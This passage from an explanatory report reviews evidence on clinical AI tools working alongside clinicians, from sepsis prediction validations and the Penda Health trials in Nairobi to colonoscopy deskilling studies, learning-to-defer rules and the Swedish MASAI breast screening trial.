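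Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Staff treat them, and 20 deteriorate anyway. The model seems to have been right about only 20% of them. If 30 others would have deteriorated without the extra treatment, it was right about 50%. Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the treatment prevented and adding them back. The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Researchers can get that from ordinary hospital records only if the records include everything that influenced both who received the treatment and how patients fared.

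A hospital could avoid the calculation by hiding the prediction for a random selection of patients and measuring accuracy on them. But once staff depend on the model, hiding its predictions may put those patients at risk. The hospital could also track patient outcomes, but these may not improve even if the model is accurate, because staff may be ignoring it or no good treatment may exist.

According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for monitoring after deployment.

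### Predicting a stand-in for the real goal

Developers can only train a model to predict what somebody has recorded, which may not be what the organisation cares about. ImpactPro, a product of the American company Optum, helps choose patients for a programme of extra care. It is meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicts their healthcare costs, which are a poor measure of need when people have unequal access to care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues drew attention to this mismatch in 2019, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recount in *Against Predictive Optimization*.

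Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs the insurer a lot. The other costs little because they cannot take time off work and rarely see a doctor. The more accurately a model predicts costs, the more reliably it will give the second person a low score, and the programme will pass over someone who needs it at least as much as the first.

A doctor who knows the second patient may well see that the score is too low. But any model is wrong about some patients, so the doctor has no reason to think that the errors all run in one direction. An auditor can find out that they do by comparing many patients' scores with a separate measure of how ill the patients are. This doesn't require a trial, but someone has to think of checking whether the model predicts the right thing, as well as how accurate it is.

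Courts and child protection agencies both use predictions of something other than the outcome they care about. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only who was arrested, and the police do not arrest equally in every neighbourhood. The Allegheny County score is supposed to reflect the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect, but it predicts whether the child will enter foster care or be the subject of repeated reports within two years. Since officials help decide which children enter foster care, the score partly predicts their own later actions.

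### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Even a model with the right target can fail when the patients change. In the late 2010s, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that warned of sepsis, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

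By these figures, only about one alert in eight, or 843, was correct. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified had not received antibiotics in time. Most of the correct alerts were therefore about patients whom doctors were already treating, so those alerts could have changed little.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis, the model's target. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model was sometimes predicting what the doctor already suspected.

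Staff could tell that most alerts were false, but when the model missed a patient, there was no alert to question. Even a run of false alerts does not show whether a model performs worse in one hospital than in another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in several independent tests. A hospital can find out where in that range the model falls for its own patients only by testing it on them.

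In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust with its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. Wang and colleagues write that Epic stopped selling the original model after the 2021 study. In August 2025, however, Epic said that more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, had the new version.

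The right alert threshold for the new version still depends heavily on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

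The measured accuracy also depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at Mass General Brigham's hospitals in Massachusetts without showing its scores to anyone. For the same patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions the researchers used. Under the definition on which the hospitals had trained the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. The model was therefore less accurate at the stage when a warning would be most useful.

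Another advantage of silent testing is that nobody acts on the predictions, so they cannot alter the outcomes. Silent testing shows how accurate a model is in a new hospital, but not whether patients would be better off if doctors saw the scores.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Some outcomes are missing from the records because of earlier decisions. In the four-system study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone took a sample of body fluid to look for infection and gave antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. If the model also missed such a patient, its error appears in the records as a correct all-clear.

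Alerts can also distort the records in the other direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order samples and antibiotics, which can turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis and make the model look more accurate. The overall rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

A bank learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. In the study of New York bail decisions, the records showed who missed a court date only among defendants whom judges had released. A model trained on such records may be quite accurate for people like those selected before and badly wrong about everyone else.

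This gap is the hardest for a human decider to notice, because nobody sees the outcomes that would reveal the error. Human experience has the same gap. A doctor who never tests young patients for a disease will go on believing that young patients do not get it. To fill the gap, someone has to collect the missing outcomes. A bank could lend small sums to a random sample of applicants it would normally reject. For sepsis, doctors could review the full notes of a random sample of patients, including those who never received antibiotics.

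### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues conclude from problems like these that organisations should generally not make important decisions about people by predicting their futures. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including ImpactPro, the Allegheny County score and COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use.

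Wang and colleagues describe a fictional state that grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. The state lacks enough data on accidents, so it predicts speeding offences instead. Children under 16 can now apply, but the data include nobody that young. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their scores, teenagers who pass start to drive less carefully because they believe they are safe, and those who fail cannot find out why. Most readers would reject this scheme, and Wang and colleagues think the main difference between it and the real systems is that the real ones are familiar.

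Three of their seven objections cover the gaps described above. The other four are that people's lives are hard to predict, that errors fall unequally on different groups, that people cannot effectively contest the decisions, and that people may change their behaviour to influence the score. For instance, officials once considered giving donated kidneys to the patients predicted to gain the most years of life. This would have favoured younger patients, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after their kidneys, since delaying the need for a transplant would have lowered their priority.

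Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing the systems' flaws would remove much of their appeal. A lender who wanted to know how its interest rates affect repayment, for example, would have to run experiments and wait years for the results instead of buying a finished product. The researchers therefore want developers to show that a system is justified before anyone uses it, so that the public doesn't have to prove that it does harm. Their 2023 draft calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says that the flaws make them fail by their developers' own standards.

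Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems, so the flaws are common. But a flawed system can still be better than what it replaced. The eight are also not a random sample, because the researchers chose widely used systems with serious consequences. Their argument does not cover software that looks for a tumour on a scan, because that software estimates a present fact rather than a future one. They also accept that the argument is weaker where a person treats the score as one factor among several. They may be conceding too much, since a person looking at one case at a time would miss most of these flaws.

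Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a prediction. You can decide whether to carry an umbrella from the forecast alone, because carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues, who discuss this example, say they have not come across a real policy problem of this kind. Bail comes fairly close, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the predicted risk on release is also the risk that jail would remove. But a court could send reminders or pay for transport instead, and the risk score does not show which defendants would then turn up.

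A prediction can also be good enough without answering exactly the right question. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) examines companies that set prices by predicting demand from past sales. They are solving the wrong problem, because past prices were not set at random, but the resulting prices often earn good profits. The approach has limits, and the paper offers a statistical test for whether a decision reached this way is the best one.

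Others accept the criticisms but doubt that rejecting formal prediction helps. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) points out that if people cannot agree on what a good outcome is, they cannot evaluate anyone's decisions, including those made without a model. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose questions for deciding whether a particular tool predicts the right thing from suitable data. These questions would let people judge each tool separately, without presuming that all such tools are illegitimate.

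Wang and colleagues suggest replacing some predictions with a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. For a programme like ImpactPro's, a lottery would be fairer, and the hospital could also learn from it which patients the programme helps. Because chance would decide who got a place, the hospital could compare patients who got one with those who didn't, and then train a model to predict who would benefit.

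All four critics later helped write a paper that offers a less sweeping test. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) summarises its argument: introducing a predictive system is a change of policy and should be compared with how people made the decisions before. Epic's sepsis model has not yet passed this test in the studies described here. The four-system study showed that the new version predicts sepsis better than the old one, but it was not designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

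## How do these partnerships fare with real patients, and over time?

To find out whether patients benefit from one of these partnerships, researchers have to study it in a working clinic. There they can measure the quality of clinicians' decisions, the time those decisions take, the treatment patients receive, and patients' health. An improvement in one of these does not necessarily lead to an improvement in another.

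### Better records in Nairobi, but no clear gain in health

Two large tests of a language model in everyday care took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. It then shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up for a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing but may then ignore the warning.

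*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. Outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer for every 14). In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the physicians who rated the records.

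In the first month, clinicians who saw the tool's red alerts left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as colleagues for whom it ran without showing alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to promote it, coached people individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. After these changes, the tool reduced errors more. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of the software and a determined campaign to get people to use it.

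A randomised trial began at Penda four days after that study ended, this time without extra incentives to follow the advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and 52 of the 103 clinical officers had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

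| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 42% | 46% |
| Started treatment after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 17% | 24% |
| Spending on antibiotics per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

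The difference in antibiotic spending was the only one in the table that was clearly larger than chance would produce. It was 15 cents per patient after adjustment, while the language model cost 4 cents.

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

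Reviewers who read 2,000 of the records gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced a success based on these ratings. But the reviewers in both Penda studies judged written records, and software that prompts people to write fuller notes can improve the record even if the patient's treatment stays the same. Where the researchers could count treatments directly, as with antibiotics for fever, they found no clear improvement, although these groups were small.

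The officers also did not follow much of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the officer's response justified only 28% of the time, which suggests that under-reliance was one reason good advice did not do more for patients.

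A 14-day measure can also miss some effects of such a tool. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual heart sound in an infant. She says that without AI Consult she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A child sent home with an undetected defect might well seem fine two weeks later, so the trial could have recorded no failure. Deaths and hospital admissions are better measures, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, according to Agweyu and colleagues.

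### Sepsis alerts that staff answered

In hospitals, more depends on how quickly people respond. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, searches patients' records for signs of sepsis. Roy Adams and colleagues followed it from 2018 to 2020 in five hospitals, where it monitored about 591,000 patients. Their 2022 paper focuses on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. According to TechNewsLit, clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for about 4,200 of them.

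After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower (interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert was confirmed promptly than among those whose alert was not, a relative reduction of 18.7%. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients with a prompt response also received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

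All of these patients had TREWS, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and has no comparison group of hospitals without the system. Even that comparison may mislead, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains. A team with too many patients may be slow to answer alerts and slow at everything else, in which case its patients would do worse whether or not the alert mattered. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 article, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, but nobody assigned the response times or the system at random.

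A trial at one centre in Thailand provides better evidence on treatment. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients there received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Only three of the review's 11 studies measured anything beyond how well the alerts predicted sepsis.

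Staff responded to TREWS alerts unusually often. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Users of most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model.

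One reason may be that the developers had asked clinicians what they wanted. The doctors liked to confirm a warning at the bedside, so TREWS raised an alert only after the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This gave up some of the advantage of early prediction so that doctors could check the alerts. Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used the system. None fully understood how the model worked, and they did not think that an explanation of a particular alert would change their decision. They came to trust TREWS by watching it with their own patients and hearing about it from colleagues. The interviews were at a single hospital where the system was popular, so the findings may not apply to reluctant users.

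### When the doctor may have seen the advice

Some studies in working clinics compare the AI's recommendations with the doctor's, but don't test whether the two do better together. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American virtual clinic. Patients with common complaints, such as a cough or urinary symptoms, answered about 25 questions in a chat. Software from K Health then suggested a diagnosis and treatment, and a physician saw the patient by video. Physicians who later reviewed the visits rated the software's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

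This does not show whether the AI helped. The treating physicians had to scroll down to see its suggestions, and nobody knows how many did. The study also had no group of physicians without access to the suggestions. It therefore compares the AI alone with physicians who may have used it.

Parts of the design also favoured the AI. The researchers left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the software gave no advice because its confidence was low. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health paid for the study and helped to run the review. But the physicians, unlike the software, had spoken to the patients, which should have given them an advantage.

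The study suggests that a physician and an AI could do better together than either does alone. Its figures imply that at least one of their two recommendations was optimal in about 86% of visits, so a physician who always chose the better one would have outperformed both the AI and the treating physicians. The AI more often recommended a necessary test or referral, while the physicians did better when patients changed their story or had a problem visible on video.

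Agreement between doctors and AI is even weaker evidence. In another 102,059 virtual visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from an AI system's list 84.2% of the time. However, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* notes that they could see the list when they chose.

The same problem affects a test of AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Each patient's clinician then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, researchers used the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments to determine their final diagnoses.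 AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good as the clinicians', except that the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

But the clinicians could read AMIE's list before forming their own opinion, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the "correct" answer was a clinician's opinion, which AMIE may have influenced. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chats led to faster or better care.

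The safety result is also limited. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. Even if 3% of conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 with no stops would still happen about one time in 20. The physicians did speak to three patients during the conversations, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care.

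### What faster work is worth

Software may still be useful if it saves time without making decisions worse. The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues released in September 2026, tested this with Prof. Valmed, a language model system certified for medical use in the European Union. In the trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatic diseases in written cases, not real patients, using either the software or conventional search tools.

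The physicians with the software averaged 94 seconds per case, and the others averaged 206, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Their accuracy was almost the same, at 33.3% and 35.0%. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the two groups had been right 22.2% and 23.3% of the time before looking anything up, so both kinds of help improved accuracy by about the same amount.

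The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the physicians who used it only matched its accuracy. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance on the software. These physicians' confidence averaged 57%, far above their accuracy, and the other group was also overconfident.

Saving nearly two minutes per case would matter in a busy clinic, but doctors may not save that time with real patients. Most of the time on a written case goes to reading and looking things up, whereas a doctor with a patient also has to talk, examine and explain. At Penda, the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI.

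### Can the human still decide without the machine?

Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability through regular reliance on a machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors measure their performance in this procedure by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

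The study was observational, however, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists an existing trend, a seasonal effect, and a change in the kind of patients as other possible causes. The researchers had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, which would have helped to rule these out. Even if AI was the cause, the endoscopists may have kept their skills but become used to AI monitoring the screen, and so searched less carefully when it was off. That habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

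A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
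|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group's small decline could easily be due to chance. But the interval extends to a rate of about 23% after the AI was removed, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they paid little attention to it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

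The inexperienced group found more polyps with AI and kept a little over half of that gain after the researchers took the AI away. But once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these endoscopists did only about as well as before they had used AI. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they neither gained nor lost skill. However, inexperienced endoscopists should improve with practice, and this group had been practising for more than a year. Without a similar group that never had AI, we cannot tell whether they would have learned more without it. The main worry about trainees is that they may never acquire a skill that their teachers risk losing.

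A Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. It found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. But the study used past records from only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

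The Penda clinicians may also have learned from their tool. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians were avoiding serious problems before the software pointed them out. Some of this may be better record-keeping, because a missing temperature or blood pressure was enough to trigger a red alert. Still, AI Consult comments only after the clinician has written something down, so clinicians get more practice and more feedback on their own work than doctors get from software that marks a polyp before they have noticed it.

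This suggests that having clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's could help prevent deskilling. Regularly scheduling work without AI could also help. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely. None of the studies described here randomly assigned clinicians to one of these measures and then tested their unaided skill. Agweyu and colleagues say researchers still need to find out which designs build skill and which erode it.

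### Why a good trial result may not last

A partnership's overall performance can hide a serious loss of human skill. In this invented example, AI marks 850 of every 1,000 polyps and an endoscopist removes them all. The endoscopist also finds 70% of the other 150 unaided, for a total of 955. After some years of relying on the AI, the endoscopist finds only 50% of the unmarked polyps, and the total falls to 925. A hospital tracking the total would see it fall by three percentage points. But without the AI, the same endoscopist would now find 500 polyps in 1,000 instead of 700, and the hospital would discover this only when the software failed or missed many more polyps than usual.

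Most of the doctors in today's short trials also learned their work before they had AI, and they draw on that training when they use it. A hospital that adopts the same software will gradually replace them with doctors who have always used it. A trial that lasts a few months cannot show how well those doctors will notice the software's mistakes.

Trial conditions are also hard to maintain. Penda's managers followed up individually with clinicians who ignored alerts, and a physician watched every AMIE conversation. A hospital that buys the software without the coaching or supervision should not expect the same results.

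The patients and the software change too. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how the Covid-19 pandemic altered the mix of patients and disrupted sepsis prediction. Halfway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one because responses had become too slow. They expected little loss of quality, but a clinician who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to relearn this when the model is replaced.

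Some benefits take years to appear. Finding more adenomas should prevent some cancers, but the extra polyps found with AI are mostly very small. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a July 2026 review, says that nobody yet knows whether finding these saves lives, because long-term studies are lacking. Doctors using AI also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, and removing these may do nothing to prevent cancer.

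A hospital could detect a loss of skill early by switching off the AI for a small random sample of routine procedures and tracking how well its doctors do. This would also give doctors regular practice without the AI. But patients in the sample would lose the benefit of the AI, and those with an inexperienced doctor would lose the most. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 31.9% before they had it.

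## Is it better to divide cases between human and machine than to share each one?

In tests on past records, sending each case to the human or the machine, whichever is likely to do better, has often beaten relying on either alone. The evidence from real patients is less direct, because the main randomised trial, in Swedish breast screening, divided some of the work and shared the rest.

In July 2025 the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the journal *Radiology* that hospitals should separate the roles of radiologists and AI. When both interpret every scan, radiologists follow some wrong suggestions and reject some right ones. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar says that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". The editorial describes three ways to separate the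 work:

- **AI first:** Software does the first part of the job, such as collecting the relevant history from the patient's record. The radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist interprets the scan, and the software then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** Software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

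A hospital could switch between these arrangements. For example, a trauma centre might have AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and the doctor go first when teaching residents. Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation, according to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*.

The first two arrangements divide the tasks in a case, so an error in one task can still lead to an error in the next. If the software's summary leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist may not know to look for its return. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that AI must become much better at handling such context before hospitals can use the AI-first arrangement widely. When the doctor goes first, someone still has to check the draft report.

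Dividing cases between doctor and machine avoids many disagreements between them, but somebody has to decide which cases go where. That still requires knowing when to trust the AI, although a hospital can now study that question using thousands of past cases instead of leaving it to a radiologist with one scan and little time. The editorial cites no trial in which separate roles beat shared ones, and recommends pilot programmes to test separate roles. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found only three experiments that divided a task in advance, too few to settle whether dividing works better than sharing.

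### How a deferral rule chooses

A deferral rule allocates cases by expected loss, which is the chance of each kind of error multiplied by how bad that error is. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the AI's expected loss on the case.
2. Estimate the human's expected loss, using people's results on similar cases.
3. Add the cost of the human's time to the human's loss.
4. Send the case to whichever has the lower total.

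Suppose a breast screening programme counts a missed cancer as a loss of 100, a needless recall for more tests as 4, and a radiologist's reading as 0.5. The table applies the rule to three invented mammograms. The AI would clear all three because it estimates that each has a chance of cancer below about 4%, the level at which a recall becomes worthwhile.

| Mammogram | AI's loss | Radiologist's loss from errors | Radiologist's loss with time | Goes to |
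|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks normal | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.57 | AI |
| Scar from an operation | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.40 | Radiologist |
| Faint pattern in dense tissue | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.70 | AI |

The AI gives the first woman a 0.1% chance of cancer, so clearing her has an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 = 0.10. With images like hers, radiologists miss a cancer 0.05% of the time and recall a healthy woman 0.5% of the time, so their expected loss is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. They are slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify their time.

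The AI gives the second woman a 3% chance of cancer. Radiologists can compare the scar with her earlier images, so they miss a cancer in 0.5% of such cases and recall 10% needlessly. The AI gives the third woman a 2% chance of cancer. Radiologists do worse with this pattern, missing a cancer in 1.6% of cases and recalling 15% needlessly. The total loss is 5.10 if the AI decides all three cases, 4.67 if a radiologist decides them all, and 3.50 with the rule.

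The third case shows why the AI should not hand over every case it is unsure about. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" to make this point. Earlier systems handed over uncertain cases at a fixed penalty, as if the person receiving them were equally good at all of them. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse, the model should answer anyway. Likewise, a model should defer less often on patients from a group the doctor is biased against. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real human decisions, so they tested the idea on partly simulated ones.

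Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for using the human's time, the best rule is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the correct diagnosis, and also rewards "defer" if the human got that case right. They prove that optimising this training score leads to the best rule in theory, although a real system has limited data to learn from.

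The weight given to human time is a judgement, like the weight given to a missed cancer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) counts each consultation with a human as a twentieth of an error. In the mammogram example, the first woman would also go to a radiologist if the programme gave a reading a weight below 0.03.

### Tests on medical images

Hospitals often cannot retrain the AI they buy, so researchers at Google and DeepMind built CoDoC, a deferral rule that works with an existing product. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer. It estimates how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at each score. Typically,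 it accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

The researchers applied CoDoC to past mammograms from 25,856 British women. If CoDoC had sent uncertain cases to the usual two readers, the programme would have found as many cancers while recalling 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48. The programme would have needed 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. CoDoC also sent more of the images from women over 70 to a radiologist, although it was not given anyone's age. The AI was less accurate for these women, and its scores evidently reflected some of that difficulty.

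For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh, but not on the two most accurate. It could hardly improve on those two even when the researchers let it learn from the answers to the test cases, because the two systems' scores did not identify enough cases where a radiologist would have done better.

All of this is simulation, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023). CoDoC assumes that clinicians would read the cases it sends them the same way they did before.

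*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI 92.3%. An ordinary deferral rule, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist for each case, reached only 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist with the AI's help, raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the AI still decided about 62% of cases alone.

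This suggests that the best system might divide some cases and share others. Agarwal and colleagues, however, found that a radiologist with AI was rarely the best choice. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the readings into one composite radiologist because no single person had read enough of the images. A composite may be steadier than any real reader. One of their best rules was based only on which of 14 findings was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. If that result holds for more images, a hospital might get much of the benefit from a simple list of who should read for each finding.

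### The Swedish breast screening trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI product called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it.

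| Risk score | Radiologists | Additional help or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | AI marks suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | AI marks suspicious areas |
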